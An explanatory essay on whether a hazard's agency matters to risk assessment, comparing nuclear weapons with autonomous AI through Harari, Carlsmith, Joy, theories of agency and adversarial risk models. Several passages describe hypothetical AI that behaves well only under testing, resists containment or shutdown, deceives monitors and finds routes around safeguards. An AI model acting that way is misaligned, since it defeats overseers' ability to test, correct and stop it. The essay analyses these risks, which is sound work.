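# Does it matter to risk assessment whether a hazard can act on its own? Nuclear weapons and autonomous AI compared

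## What is the argument that a hazard's agency matters?

A stored nuclear warhead can't kill anyone unless a person orders its use or something goes wrong, such as a fire, a fall or a circuit fault. An autonomous system selects and carries out actions without a human approving each one. If it pursues an outcome, it may continue after its builders change their minds, and it may switch methods when they obstruct it. Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) conclude from this that AI and nuclear weapons are different kinds of danger, and that habits of thought from one will mislead people about the other. Others reply that a technology's power, the number of people who can obtain it and the quality of the institutions around it matter more than whether it acts on its own.

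The disagreement is about risk assessment, which means working out what can go wrong, how likely it is, how bad it would be and over what period. Assessors start from a hazard, a thing or situation that could cause harm, whether or not it ever does. A frozen lake is a hazard. The risk it poses depends on who walks on it, in which month, and how deep the water is. The US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives a standard way of spelling this out, in four questions:

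1. What can happen, and in particular what can go wrong?
2. How likely is it?
3. What would the consequences be?
4. Over what time might it happen?

The first three questions come from a 1981 paper by Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick. The report's committee added the fourth, following work by Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, because a one-in-a-hundred chance means little unless we know whether it covers next year or the next century. Analysts sometimes combine the answers in a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability that the damage will exceed that level within the chosen period.

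The committee defined the nuclear weapons hazard more broadly than the warhead, to include the material, designs, engineering, production and equipment that allow someone to make and launch weapons, or threaten to. People run this apparatus and make plans, although the warhead itself selects nothing. Anyone who contrasts an inert bomb with an active AI system must therefore decide whether they are comparing two machines or two arrangements of machines and people.

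An inert technology selects no actions, so it can cause harm only through a human decision, an accident or a failure. The argument's working definition of agency is selecting actions because of their expected results and changing them when circumstances change. An agent in this sense need not be conscious or morally responsible, and philosophers disagree about where agency begins.

### Harari: bombs do not decide

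The best-known version of the argument comes from the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari. He made it at the CogX Festival in London in September 2023, in a talk that Taylor (2023) reported for *Fortune* in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*. Harari said AI was unlike any earlier tool because it could make decisions without a person. "Atom bombs could not make decisions," he said, adding that a human had decided to bomb Hiroshima.

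Harari, in *Nexus*, a 2024 history of information networks, extended the point to weapons in general: "Knives and bombs do not themselves decide whom to kill." He reasoned that earlier inventions always added to human power because people still decided how to use them. AI can process information by itself, so it can take over those decisions. By then he had also stopped calling AI a tool, writing that it "isn't a tool" but an agent. He was still making the argument in January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where, according to The Christian Post, he described AI as a knife that can choose for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder.

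Harari counts a machine as an agent only if it learns and arrives at actions that nobody programmed into it, so running without supervision is not enough. In *We Can Split The Atom But Not Distinguish Truth*, he and Sorkin discussed a coffee machine. If it makes coffee when somebody presses a button, it is merely automatic, because it follows its programmers' instructions. Harari would call it an AI if it watched a customer for a few weeks, predicted that she would like an espresso and made one unasked. He would be surer still if it invented a new drink.

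### Carlsmith: contamination does not try to spread

Harari's contrast concerns the choice that precedes the harm. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith focuses more on what happens afterwards, when people try to limit the damage. He observes that the damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown may be terrible but "remains passive". Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up and contain, but "it isn't *trying* to not get cleaned up, or *trying* to spread". A capable AI system that sought power would try to spread and to resist containment, perhaps with greater intelligence than the people who wanted to contain it.

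Carlsmith's choice of contamination rather than a bomb sharpens the comparison, because a warhead stays where people put it, while contamination spreads through wind and water without anyone deciding that it should. He thus grants from the start that a hazard without agency can spread by itself and defeat some attempts to contain it. But it does not spread in response to those attempts, so when a crew starts digging up radioactive caesium in one field, the caesium does not react by moving to the next.

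Carlsmith also draws his line in a different place from Harari. Harari treats AI as such as the agent. For Carlsmith the line runs between strategically sophisticated, power-seeking agents and everything else, and "everything else" includes many of the ways in which AI can go wrong. A faulty AI system that does not seek power may do a lot of harm, but the power it already has limits the harm, and it will not resist when people move to stop it. On this view a badly designed medical program belongs with the contamination. (Whether power-seeking systems are likely to exist is a further matter, for which Carlsmith offers a separate argument in six premises.)

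Carlsmith notes that, depending on what counts as an agent, people made agents long ago by breeding animals. A guard dog, for example, decides whom to bite. But he thinks an artificial agent that can plan, learn and communicate at least as well as its makers would be new.

### Four claims that usually travel together

Harari and Carlsmith both move quickly between four separate ideas, and each idea is mainly relevant to a different question in a risk assessment.

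| Claim | What it amounts to | Question it chiefly changes |
|---|---|---|
| No decision | Harm needs no human decision | What can happen? |
| Adaptation | The hazard changes its behaviour in response to defences | How likely is it? |
| Growth | The hazard can increase its own power or make further hazards | What would the consequences be? |
| Restraint | People no longer protect themselves by holding back | Over what time? |

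Stated without qualification, the no-decision claim is also true of nuclear weapons, because an accident can happen without anyone deciding on it. The claim marks a difference only if it means that the machine picks an action that harms people, when no person picked that action or wanted that result. Even then, people have chosen the machine's goal and switched it on. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari and Gardels discussed the algorithms that choose what social media users see. The companies gave these algorithms the task of keeping people on the platforms for longer. On Harari's account, the algorithms came to favour posts that stir up hatred and fear because such posts hold attention, although no executive had asked for that.

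If that can happen, an assessor has more scenarios to consider. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two pathways by which AI might cause human extinction, one through accidents and misuse and the other through systems whose own goals conflict with human interests. An assessor who listed only how people might abuse a system and how its parts might break would omit the second pathway. Assessing nuclear risk also involves many scenarios. The National Academies committee had to consider everything from a single small weapon on a battlefield to the destruction of several large cities, as well as terrorism. Harari therefore overstates the contrast in *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, when he writes that nuclear technology posed one major threat that everyone could imagine, whereas AI creates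 hundreds, many of them hard to imagine.

Adaptation affects the second question, likelihood, because a safeguard against a hazard that adapts has no fixed strength. A flood wall stops any flood below its height, and the river does not adapt to get past it. In Carlsmith's contrasting example, an employer keeps a contractor named Bob away from the company bank account. The precaution works while Bob is a poor hacker. If he becomes a good one, it may fail, and the employer may not find out.

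A hazard's agency can also make the evidence about its risk less reliable. An AI system with bad objectives and a good grasp of its situation might have reason to behave well whenever people were testing it, so a clean test record would be weaker evidence of safety. Carlsmith points out that planes, rockets and nuclear plants never try to look safer than they are. The National Academies committee warns more generally that past records are valid as statistics only if the system has not changed since. Nuclear arsenals also fail that condition, because policies, equipment and politics all change. An adaptive hazard differs in that testing it or guarding against it can itself cause the change.

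Adaptation does not require planning, though. Carlsmith retells an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria bred simulated organisms and wanted to limit how fast they copied themselves. After each mutation, the program paused, measured the mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The population soon contained organisms that stopped replicating during the test and started again outside it. When Ofria randomised the test's inputs to make it harder to recognise, the organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. Mutation and selection got past both safeguards by trial and error, without any organism planning ahead. A hazard that could plan might get past a safeguard on its first attempt, with no earlier failures for people to notice.

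Harari (2023) argued in *AI And The Future Of Humanity* that "nukes cannot produce more powerful nukes", while AI can produce more powerful AI. Nuclear weapons did become more powerful, but only because people improved them. An assessor can begin to estimate how bad a nuclear war could be from the number and yield of existing weapons. If a hazard can enlarge itself, its current size does not limit the harm it could do in this way. Such growth also leaves less time to respond, which was Harari's reason for urging governments to act quickly.

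Carlsmith also argues that agency makes it harder to learn from mistakes. A collapsed bridge does limited harm, and engineers build the next one better. A system that gathers power becomes harder to stop as it goes, so people may not be able to risk the errors through which most technologies became safe. But some technologies without agency can also grow. Carlsmith's own comparison here is an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory. He concedes in a footnote that pathogens and computer viruses are closer analogies than contamination is, but maintains that they lack the agency and intelligence he has in mind.

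The restraint claim concerns what people can achieve by not acting. If everyone with access to a nuclear arsenal kept a resolution never to use it, the risk of accident and failure would remain. If everyone with access to an autonomous system likewise never misused it, that risk would remain, along with the risk from whatever the system selects on its own. The difference grows with time. A government that has been reckless with its arsenal for ten years can still lower the risk by behaving better. After a loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, better behaviour would come too late. Until then restraint still helps, and Harari's own advice depends on this. In the London talk he urged developers to separate development from deployment, arguing that nobody has to release everything they build.

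Harari and Carlsmith give different reasons why restraint would stop working, and only Carlsmith's needs agency. When Gardels asked whether companies could simply pull the plug on a dangerous model, Harari answered that this would work only on a very small scale, because once AI is used throughout the world's armies, hospitals and schools, nobody can shut all of them down. His reason is dependence, which applies equally to the internet, a parallel he offers himself, and it would hold even if no AI system ever resisted anything. Carlsmith's reason is that the system would resist, working to keep its power against the people who want to take it away.

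### A strong thesis and a weak one

How much agency matters depends on how closely it connects the four claims. Swoboda and colleagues rewrote popular arguments against worrying about AI as numbered premises with a conclusion, and presented them as reconstructions rather than anyone's exact position. The argument that agency matters benefits from the same treatment, though neither Harari nor Carlsmith has endorsed every line below.

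The strong thesis runs as follows.

1. A nuclear weapon selects no actions. It does harm only through a human decision, an accident or a failure.
2. A system with agency selects actions because of their expected results, and changes them when people interfere.
3. Because of this, and not because of its power or the number of people with access to it, such a system can do harm that nobody decided on, adapt to defences, increase its own power and carry on when people hold back.
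4. Together these features alter the answers to all four questions of risk assessment, and by more than differences in power, access or institutions do.
5. Therefore agency is the key variable, and a hazard that has it differs in kind from one that does not.

The weak thesis asks for less.

1. The answers to the four questions depend on many properties of a hazard and its surroundings, including power, access and institutions.
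2. With all of those held equal, giving a hazard agency can still change at least one answer.
3. Some effects that people put down to agency also occur without it, and agency with little power behind it does little harm.
4. Therefore agency is one variable among several. Assessors should include it, and its weight will differ from case to case.

The third premise of the strong version is the hardest to defend, because the virus grows without agency and Ofria's organisms adapted without it. A defender can reasonably answer that foresight would let a single hazard do all four things at once, against defences it had never met. But the claim is then about a combination of properties rather than agency alone. Carlsmith also describes dangerous systems as needing a combination of advanced capabilities, the ability to make and carry out plans, and what he calls strategic awareness, which is a good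 enough understanding of the world to see what gaining power over people would bring. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, makes plans but poses no threat because it models only the game.

The phrase "in kind" can mean very little without a test. One workable test is whether assessors need a different method or only different numbers. If they could account for an adaptive hazard by assigning each safeguard a higher chance of failure, the difference would be one of degree. If no fixed number would work, because the right one depends on which safeguards people install, the method would have to change. Even this test might not separate nuclear weapons from AI. The people around a warhead have agency even though the warhead does not, so analysts of nuclear risk already use a method designed for thinking opponents. It is called red teaming, and it involves a group taking the adversary's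 part and looking for ways through the defences.

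## Where is the line between an inert thing and an agent?

Both the strong and the weak thesis assume that an assessor can tell which hazards have agency. This seems easy for a crate of explosive or an AI agent, meaning an AI model connected to tools and set to carry out multi-step tasks largely by itself. It is less obvious for landmines, germs, computer worms and homing missiles, which also do things that nobody orders at the time.

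### From the explosive to the AI agent

A stored explosive can do harm without a human decision, because it may catch fire or become unstable with age. But it does not respond to the bunker around it, so doubling the thickness of the walls does not change how it explodes.

A landmine is a little closer to being an agent, because its victim sets it off. Somebody chose to lay it, perhaps decades earlier, but nobody decides to kill the particular farmer who steps on it. Like a motion-sensitive light switch, it gives a fixed response to a stimulus. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, treat such a switch as having a small amount of the most basic form of agency. Some mines carry an extra fuse that fires when a deminer lifts them. The designer foresaw this defence and built in the response, but the mine does not adapt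 to methods that the designer did not foresee.

Pathogens spread without any human decision, and they do respond to defences. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) notes that bacteria became resistant to overused antibiotics, mosquitoes to the insecticide DDT that people used to try to eliminate them, and malaria parasites to several drugs. The bacteria that happened to survive left descendants, as the organisms in Ofria's simulation did, but no bacterium worked out how to survive.

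A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without any user having to open it. After someone writes and releases it, it can keep spreading for years. But a typical worm makes exact copies of itself, so selection can't produce a better one. If it gets in through a particular flaw and an administrator fixes that flaw, the copies keep trying it and failing. Pathogens and worms can both do open-ended harm without having any aim.

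A homing missile needs someone to fire it, but then it steers itself. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, used a similar weapon, a target-seeking torpedo, to explain how a machine could have a built-in purpose. A gun serves its owner's purpose, but the owner can also fire it at random. A clock runs in an orderly way but doesn't move toward any final state. The torpedo differs from both because signals from the target continually correct its course, which engineers call negative feedback. The idea came out of Wiener and Bigelow's war work. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, they had tried and failed to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it.

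Rosenblueth and his co-authors thought that purposeful behaviour came in degrees. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, while a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be. A missile that aims ahead of its target does the same as the cat. If the target aircraft turns, the missile turns too. But if the aircraft drops a flare, a simple heat-seeking missile may follow the flare, and the next missile of the same model will make the same mistake.

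Someone gives an AI agent a goal, and the agent works out the steps. In one of Chai and Railton's examples, a user asks for a cinema ticket. The agent checks what is showing, reads reviews, considers what the user has liked before and buys the ticket. If a safeguard blocks one of these steps, the agent can look for another way to finish the task. Chai and Railton worry that an agent might plan to stop people from turning it off, deceive those who monitor it, or quietly divert resources to itself. Experiments are needed to find out how far existing systems do such things.

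These six cases differ in several unrelated ways, so it is hard to rank them on a single scale from inert thing to agent. A landmine triggers itself and does little else. A worm copies itself but doesn't usually evolve. A pathogen evolves but doesn't plan, and an AI agent can plan without copying itself. The missile seems more like an agent than the pathogen does because it steers towards something, yet it can explode only once, while a pathogen can cause a pandemic.

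Chai and Railton reject the single ladder for a similar reason. They describe seven capacities that a system may have to different degrees:

1. representing its surroundings, its own state and the things it could do;
2. having goals and directing resources towards them;
3. attaching expected values to possible actions;
4. selecting and starting an action on that basis;
5. planning a sequence of actions and monitoring its own progress;
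6. learning when results differ from what it expected;
7. doing all this without outside control.

A sponge larva can swim towards light and dodge immediate threats, but it can't plan. A robot vacuum cleaner can learn the layout of a room. Chai and Railton regard both as low-level agents, fundamentally different from a grain of sand in a current, even if the sand follows the same path. If they are right, inert things and agents differ in kind, but the line between them falls among things far simpler than an AI agent. Agents differ from one another by degree in many ways, and one can be more agent-like than another in some respects and less in others.

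### Joy's line: a bomb goes off once

More than twenty years before Harari compared AI with atom bombs, Joy argued that new technologies posed a different sort of threat from nuclear weapons. Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, made the argument in an essay in *Wired* in April 2000. He was worried about robots, engineered organisms and "nanobots" (hypothetical molecular-scale machines), which he thought differed from nuclear weapons because they could replicate themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once," he wrote, whereas one bot can become many. If the number doubles each generation, one bot becomes more than a million in twenty generations.

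Choice plays almost no part in Joy's argument. One of his main examples was "gray goo", a scenario from the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler in which tiny replicators outcompete living things and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. A laboratory accident could start it, and the replicators would not need to decide anything. Joy also expected that intelligent robots might exist by 2030, but even with these he emphasised the danger that they could make evolved copies of themselves.

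So one can draw a sharp contrast with nuclear weapons without mentioning agency, which is a problem for the strong thesis. But Joy's line also has problems. It groups the worm with the bacterium, though they call for different defences. If the number of copies doubles each generation, a defence that destroys slightly more than half of them each time will eventually eliminate them, provided the copies don't change and it keeps destroying the same fraction. If the copies evolve, the survivors will tend to be the ones the defence handles badly, and it may stop working. Joy also relied on a second difference, that nuclear weapons needed rare materials and closely guarded information, while the new technologies would need only knowledge. He doubted that anyone could build adequate shields in time and concluded that people should give up some lines of research.

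Hossaini (2025) raises a similar worry in *Modelling the Threat from AI* and bases it on a biological account of agency. Bacteria, slime moulds and insects had robust agency long before cognition evolved, Hossaini argues, so machines that sought out energy and reproduced could become invasive without being very intelligent. On this account, present AI systems lack this kind of agency because they pursue only the goals that people assign to them. The proposed safeguards include audits of energy use and containment methods borrowed from epidemiology. These might well catch a machine that spread by reproducing, but they would be much less effective against an AI agent that planned its way past a safeguard without copying itself or using more electricity than usual.

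### Rival accounts of agency

People disagree about where agency begins partly because they use the concept for different purposes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asked how a person playing chess against a computer could predict its moves. The player could trace what happens physically inside the machine, which Dennett called the physical stance, or work through its program, which he called the design stance. The best chess computers of 1971 were already too complicated for either method to be practical. A player's best hope was to assume that the machine was rational and work out which move made most sense, given the goals of chess and the information it had.

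Dennett called this the intentional stance. Anything whose behaviour we can sometimes explain and predict this way is an intentional system, whether or not it really has beliefs or desires. Which stance to take is a practical choice. A player can treat the computer as a rational opponent while a repairman treats the same computer as a set of circuits.

This helps predict what a hazard will do next, but it counts a great many things as agents. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett discusses Dennett's view that we can take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat, which "wants" the room to be at 65 degrees. Bennett adds a condition about unity. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and saying that it is after food shows what all this behaviour has in common, which a purely physiological description probably wouldn't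 show. Similarly, an assessor planning safeguards can simply describe the route to harm if a hazard has only one, but if the hazard will take whichever route is open, the assessor needs to know what outcome the routes lead to.

The humanist account defines agency much more strictly. Margaryan (2025) wrote *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, in reply to Harari's claim that AI is an agent and not a tool. For Margaryan, an agent acts with forethought and intention, and can also regulate and reflect on its own conduct. Machines can't currently do this, so Margaryan considers AI a tool. Margaryan also objects that talk of machine agency takes agency away from people or, in the philosopher Thomas Fuchs's view, hands it to whoever designs and controls the machines.

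That is a reasonable concern if the question is who should answer for the harm, but it doesn't help an assessor judge whether a safeguard will hold. Bacteria get past antibiotics without forethought or reflection. Forethought matters most here of Margaryan's requirements, because a hazard that had it could prepare for a defence in advance. But it is also the requirement AI agents come closest to meeting, at least if forming and revising a plan is enough. Someone could accept Margaryan's account of human agency and still expect some tools to work around their safeguards.

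*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if those actions had different effects. This definition doesn't depend on mental states. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so by this definition it isn't an agent.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise it is in the left-hand square. The floor is icy. The mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slides the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of reaching the cheese is

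0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30, so it should choose right. Now suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four, which swaps the two figures. A mouse that knows about the ice will now choose left and count on slipping, and this change of policy marks it as an agent.

The method can also distinguish an agent's goals from the means it uses to reach them. If the mouse's position stopped affecting whether it got the cheese, the mouse would no longer adjust to the ice, because it cares about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

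### Would its behaviour change if the defence changed?

Of these accounts, the causal one is closest to what a risk assessor needs. A safeguard changes what a hazard's actions lead to, much as the ice does for the mouse, and the assessor wants to know whether the hazard will then act differently. A change in behaviour counts as a sign of agency only if the hazard changes course because of where the new course will lead, as the mouse does. Floodwater changes course when somebody builds a wall, but it would flow around the wall whether or not there was a town on the other side.

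Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat whose heater has started to cool the room. The existing thermostat doesn't adapt, so on its own it isn't an agent. A simple homing missile doesn't seem to adapt either. If a technician crossed its steering wires so that the command to turn left made it turn right, it would veer away from the target and never correct the error. A human pilot would probably notice and compensate. The missile therefore fails the causal test of 2022, although it is purposeful on the feedback account of 1943.

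If an agent is anything whose response depends on what the response achieves, then a population of bacteria is an agent. Resistance spreads under antibiotics because resistant bacteria leave more descendants. If resistance made no difference to survival, the antibiotic would not make it spread. No bacterium is trying to achieve anything, so this result is awkward for anyone who thinks agency requires aims, but it is the right result for estimating how long an antibiotic will keep working.

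The answer also depends on what we include in the hazard. Kenton and colleagues point out that a thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the strange heater. Most of the cases here would also count as agents if we included their designers.

| Hazard | Does the thing itself adapt? | Do its copies adapt over time? | Does it adapt if we include the people behind it? |
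|---|---|---|---|
| Stored explosive | No | It makes none | Yes: a thief can pick a less guarded store |
| Landmine | No | It makes none | Yes: an army can lay mines elsewhere |
| Pathogen | Mostly no | Yes, by evolution | Only if someone is engineering or spreading it |
| Computer worm | Only in ways its author programmed | Not if the copies are exact | Yes: the author can rewrite it |
| Homing missile | It steers, but by a fixed method | It makes none | Yes: engineers can improve the next model |
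| AI agent | Yes, if it learns of the defence and can find another route | It makes none in ordinary use | Yes |

The last column says yes almost everywhere. A warhead fails the test and a nuclear-armed state passes it, so an assessor has to say where the hazard begins and ends before applying it. (A partly automatic launch system, such as the Soviet one, moves an arsenal towards the landmine, which is still some way from the AI agent.)

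Critics have found a more technical version of the same problem. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes two versions of essentially the same causal model, one with separate variables for the rules that govern behaviour and one without. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent only in the version with those variables. The critics also object that the procedure is theoretical and that people can't apply it in practice. Kenton and colleagues accept that the results depend on which variables a modeller includes. This is a serious weakness for a general theory of agency. It matters less to an assessor with a particular safeguard in mind, who can fix the boundary and ask a narrower question. The assessor should then state the boundary along with the answer.

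Kenton and colleagues held that a policy produced by reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, is generally not an agent once training stops, because it is frozen. Many AI agents also run on models whose internal settings stay fixed during use, but they can still read an error message, or a notice about a new rule, and change their plans halfway through a task. Kenton and colleagues remark that it is easy to tell a human in ordinary language that an action now has different consequences. People can tell a language model in the same way, so frozen settings don't by themselves make an AI agent inert. But an AI agent can't plan around a defence it has no sign of, just as the mouse adjusts only to ice it has learned about. Keeping a safeguard secret can therefore help against an AI agent, though it makes no difference to a landmine.

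Passing the test shows that a hazard adapts but not how well, and to judge that an assessor needs something like Chai and Railton's list of capacities. Appearances are an unreliable guide. Barnaby Crook argues in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* that people recognise agents largely by features such as a body and self-propelled movement. A video recommender has neither and acts only when a user prompts it, but it is strongly goal-directed and tailors its choices closely to each user. Crook calls a system adversarial if it behaves as if it were maximising something that depends on people acting against their own considered goals. Because the definition says "as if", an assessor can apply it by observing what the system does, without proving that it wants anything, even though the word "agent" may affect people's judgement.

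Hazards that adapt do so at very different speeds. Drug resistance may take years to spread through a bacterial population. The author of a computer worm might need a few days to write a new version. An AI agent blocked by a safeguard could try another route within the same task, so an estimate of the safeguard's strength might be out of date before anyone had reviewed the first attempt.

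## How do the calculations change when a hazard can respond to defences?

Most risk calculations assume that a safeguard stays about as strong as when it was last measured. The best-known method is probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into events, gives each a probability and combines them. Engineers developed it for nuclear reactors and similar systems. Suppose a reactor's cooling pump fails one year in 100, the backup pump then fails to start one time in 50, and the operators miss the problem one time in 10. The chance of all three happening in a given year is 1/100 × 1/50 × 1/10, or one in 50,000. The assessor draws every such sequence as a branch of a diagram called an event tree, then adds up the probabilities of the branches that end in an accident.

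A shorter version fits into a formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability that a dangerous event happens in a given period. Vulnerability is the probability that it gets past the safeguards if it happens, and consequence is the loss if it does. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) traces this approach back to nineteenth-century forecasts of flooding on the Thames. Suppose a river reaches a dangerous height one year in 50, the levee then fails one time in 10, and a failure costs $20 million. The expected loss is 1/50 × 1/10 × $20 million, or $40,000 a year. Halving the levee's chance of failing also halves the expected loss, because a stronger levee doesn't make the river rise more often.

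Even with floods, where the hazard does not respond to defences, the three terms can affect one another. The National Research Council committee noted that better protection encourages people to build on the flood plain, which raises the damage when a levee fails. Still, the committee considered the US government's models of earthquakes, floods and hurricanes close to the state of the art, partly because researchers had checked them against real events.

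### Why terrorism analysts disputed the formula

After the September 2001 attacks, the United States merged 22 federal agencies into a Department of Homeland Security, and Congress urged it to work with the national laboratories on assessing risks. The laboratories proposed probabilistic risk assessment (Brown and Cox, 2011, *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*). The department's first bioterrorism assessment, in 2006, used an event tree that treated terrorists' decisions as random events, with probabilities that didn't depend on how much harm an attack would do.

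The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* objected in 2008 that terrorists choose targets and methods for the harm they expect to cause, so threat depends on vulnerability and consequence. If a government fortifies one airport, an attack on another may become more likely, so the defender can't lower one term of the formula and assume that the others will stay the same. Two years later, the National Research Council concluded that multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence was not an adequate way to calculate terrorism risk. An analyst will overstate what a defence achieves by ignoring that terrorists can switch targets, or understate it by ignoring that the defence may deter them altogether.

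Terrorism is also hard to assess because large attacks are rare, but this difficulty has nothing to do with agency. The same committee described the delta east of San Francisco, where some 1,800 kilometres of fragile levees lie near the San Andreas Fault. An earthquake could breach many of them, let in salt water and cut off much of Los Angeles's water supply for months. This has never happened, so there is no good data on it either. But strengthening the levees would not cause the earthquake to strike somewhere else, whereas defending one target might lead terrorists to attack another.

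### Chance and strategy

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, worked out how a defender should divide a limited budget among several sites, assuming that each unit of spending at a site reduces the loss there by a fixed amount. The defender should concentrate the money on the sites where it does most good if chance decides where the harm falls, but spread it to reduce the loss at the worst-exposed site if a strategist decides.

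In an invented example, an attack or accident would cause a loss of 100 at one site and 80 at another. The defender has 6 units to spend, and each unit reduces the loss by 10 at the first site or by 5 at the second.

| How the defender spends 6 units | Loss at first site | Loss at second site | Average loss if each site is equally likely | Loss if a strategist chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the first site | 40 | 80 | 60 | 80 |
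| All on the second site | 100 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| 3⅓ on the first, 2⅔ on the second | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

If the hazard strikes at random, the defender should put all the defences at the first site, where each unit prevents twice as much loss. This reduces the average loss to 60. But an attacker who can see the defences will strike the unprotected second site and cause a loss of 80. The defender can limit the loss to 66.7 by dividing the defences so that an attack on either site would cause the same loss. Moving any more units to the first site would make the second a better target.

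A defender may not know whether the hazard is chance or a strategist. If the probability of a strategist is *q*, spending everything on the first site gives an expected loss of 60 + 20*q*, while equalising gives 66.7 whatever *q* is. When *q* is below one third, the defender does better to treat the hazard as chance and spend everything on the first site, even though a strategist would then do more damage.

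Golany and colleagues also found that neither solution matches the common practice of dividing a budget in proportion. In this example, a split in proportion to the possible losses, 100 to 80, happens to match the equalising one. But if each unit saved 8 at the second site, the proportional split would leave a worst loss of 66.7, although the defender could reduce it to about 62.

All of this assumes that the strategist can see where the defender spent the money. A strategist who knew only the original losses would strike the first site, expecting to do 100 of damage, but would do only 40 if the defender had spent everything there.

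A strategist can also decide how hard to try. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) models a government that has to protect people from both. In the model, more spending on defence can lead an attacker to put in more effort, to compensate for the lower chance of success, or less effort, because the attack no longer seems worth it.

A simple example shows both effects. Suppose success is worth 100 to an attacker, and the chance of success is the attacker's effort divided by the sum of effort and defence. For an attacker who weighs effort against expected gain, the best level of effort is then as follows.

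| Defence | Attacker's best effort | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 80% |
| 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 64 | 16 | 20% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |

If the defender raised spending from 4 to 25 and assumed the attacker's effort would stay at 16, the formula would give the attacker a 39% chance of success, but the true figure would be 50%. If the defender then raised spending to 64 and assumed the attacker's effort would stay at 25, the formula would give 28%, but the true figure would be 20%. An analyst who ignores the attacker's response might therefore be too optimistic about the first increase and too pessimistic about the second. Zhuang and Bier warned that their model was for qualitative insight, since real defenders can seldom estimate the quantities it requires.

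### Estimates that defeat or fulfil themselves

*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) defended the use of expert probabilities for terrorist attacks. It argued that all probabilities depend on what the assessor currently knows, and that in this respect there is "no fundamental difference" between terrorism and natural or engineered systems. Gerald Brown, an operations researcher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, and the risk consultant Tony Cox disagreed and answered with a series of small counterexamples.

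In one example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker knows the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work, so he carries out the one in the middle. Whatever order the experts choose, the attacks they rank highest will not happen, so their estimate is self-defeating.

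In another case, the attacker has little idea which attacks would work, so he attempts whichever one the defender's experts rank as most likely to succeed. This makes their estimate self-fulfilling, and a random ranking would have been just as accurate. The same ranking could therefore be wrong about one attacker and right about another, and no one could judge its accuracy without knowing how the attacker would use it.

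Earthquakes don't depend on seismologists' forecasts, so neither problem arises with them. But both examples depend on the attacker learning what the experts think. A government that kept its assessments secret would avoid these problems, though its visible spending might still reveal some of them.

### An attacker who does research first

Secrecy would not help in Brown and Cox's main example, because the attacker never looks at the defender's assessment. He has the resources for only one of two attacks. Both sides know at the start that attack A has a 30% chance of succeeding and attack B a 60% chance, and that a successful attack would kill a million people. The attacker wants only to succeed, so he will choose the attack that seems more likely to work. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the toll of either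 to 200,000.

On these figures the attacker should choose B, and a conventional analysis would recommend defending heavily against B. That defence saves 900,000 lives in the 60% of cases where B would have succeeded, an expected saving of 540,000. Light protection against both saves 800,000 lives in the same 60% of cases, an expected saving of 480,000.

Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that he learns it will, in which case he goes ahead. Otherwise he switches to A, which has a 30% chance of success. Defending against B still saves 540,000 expected lives, but light protection against both now saves

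0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

So the defender should split the budget, even though only the attacker has learned anything new about either attack. Without his research, he would have tried B and failed 40% of the time, but now he tries A in all of those cases instead. This adds 120,000 to the expected deaths if there are no defences, and heavy protection against B does not prevent these deaths.

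An attacker's research does not always affect his choice. If he could learn only whether B's chance of success was 80% or 40%, and whether A's was 35% or 25%, he would choose B whatever he found, and the conventional recommendation would be correct. A defender therefore needs to ask what an attacker could discover that would change his mind.

Often the defender won't know what the attacker can research. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means listing the possibilities and picking the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest. On their figures, defending against B leaves 60,000 expected deaths if the attacker can't do useful research, 180,000 if he can research only B, and 342,000 if he can research both attacks and prefers A when both would work. Light protection against both leaves 120,000 in the first case and 144,000 in the other two. Its worst case is lower, so the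 robust choice is to split the defence.

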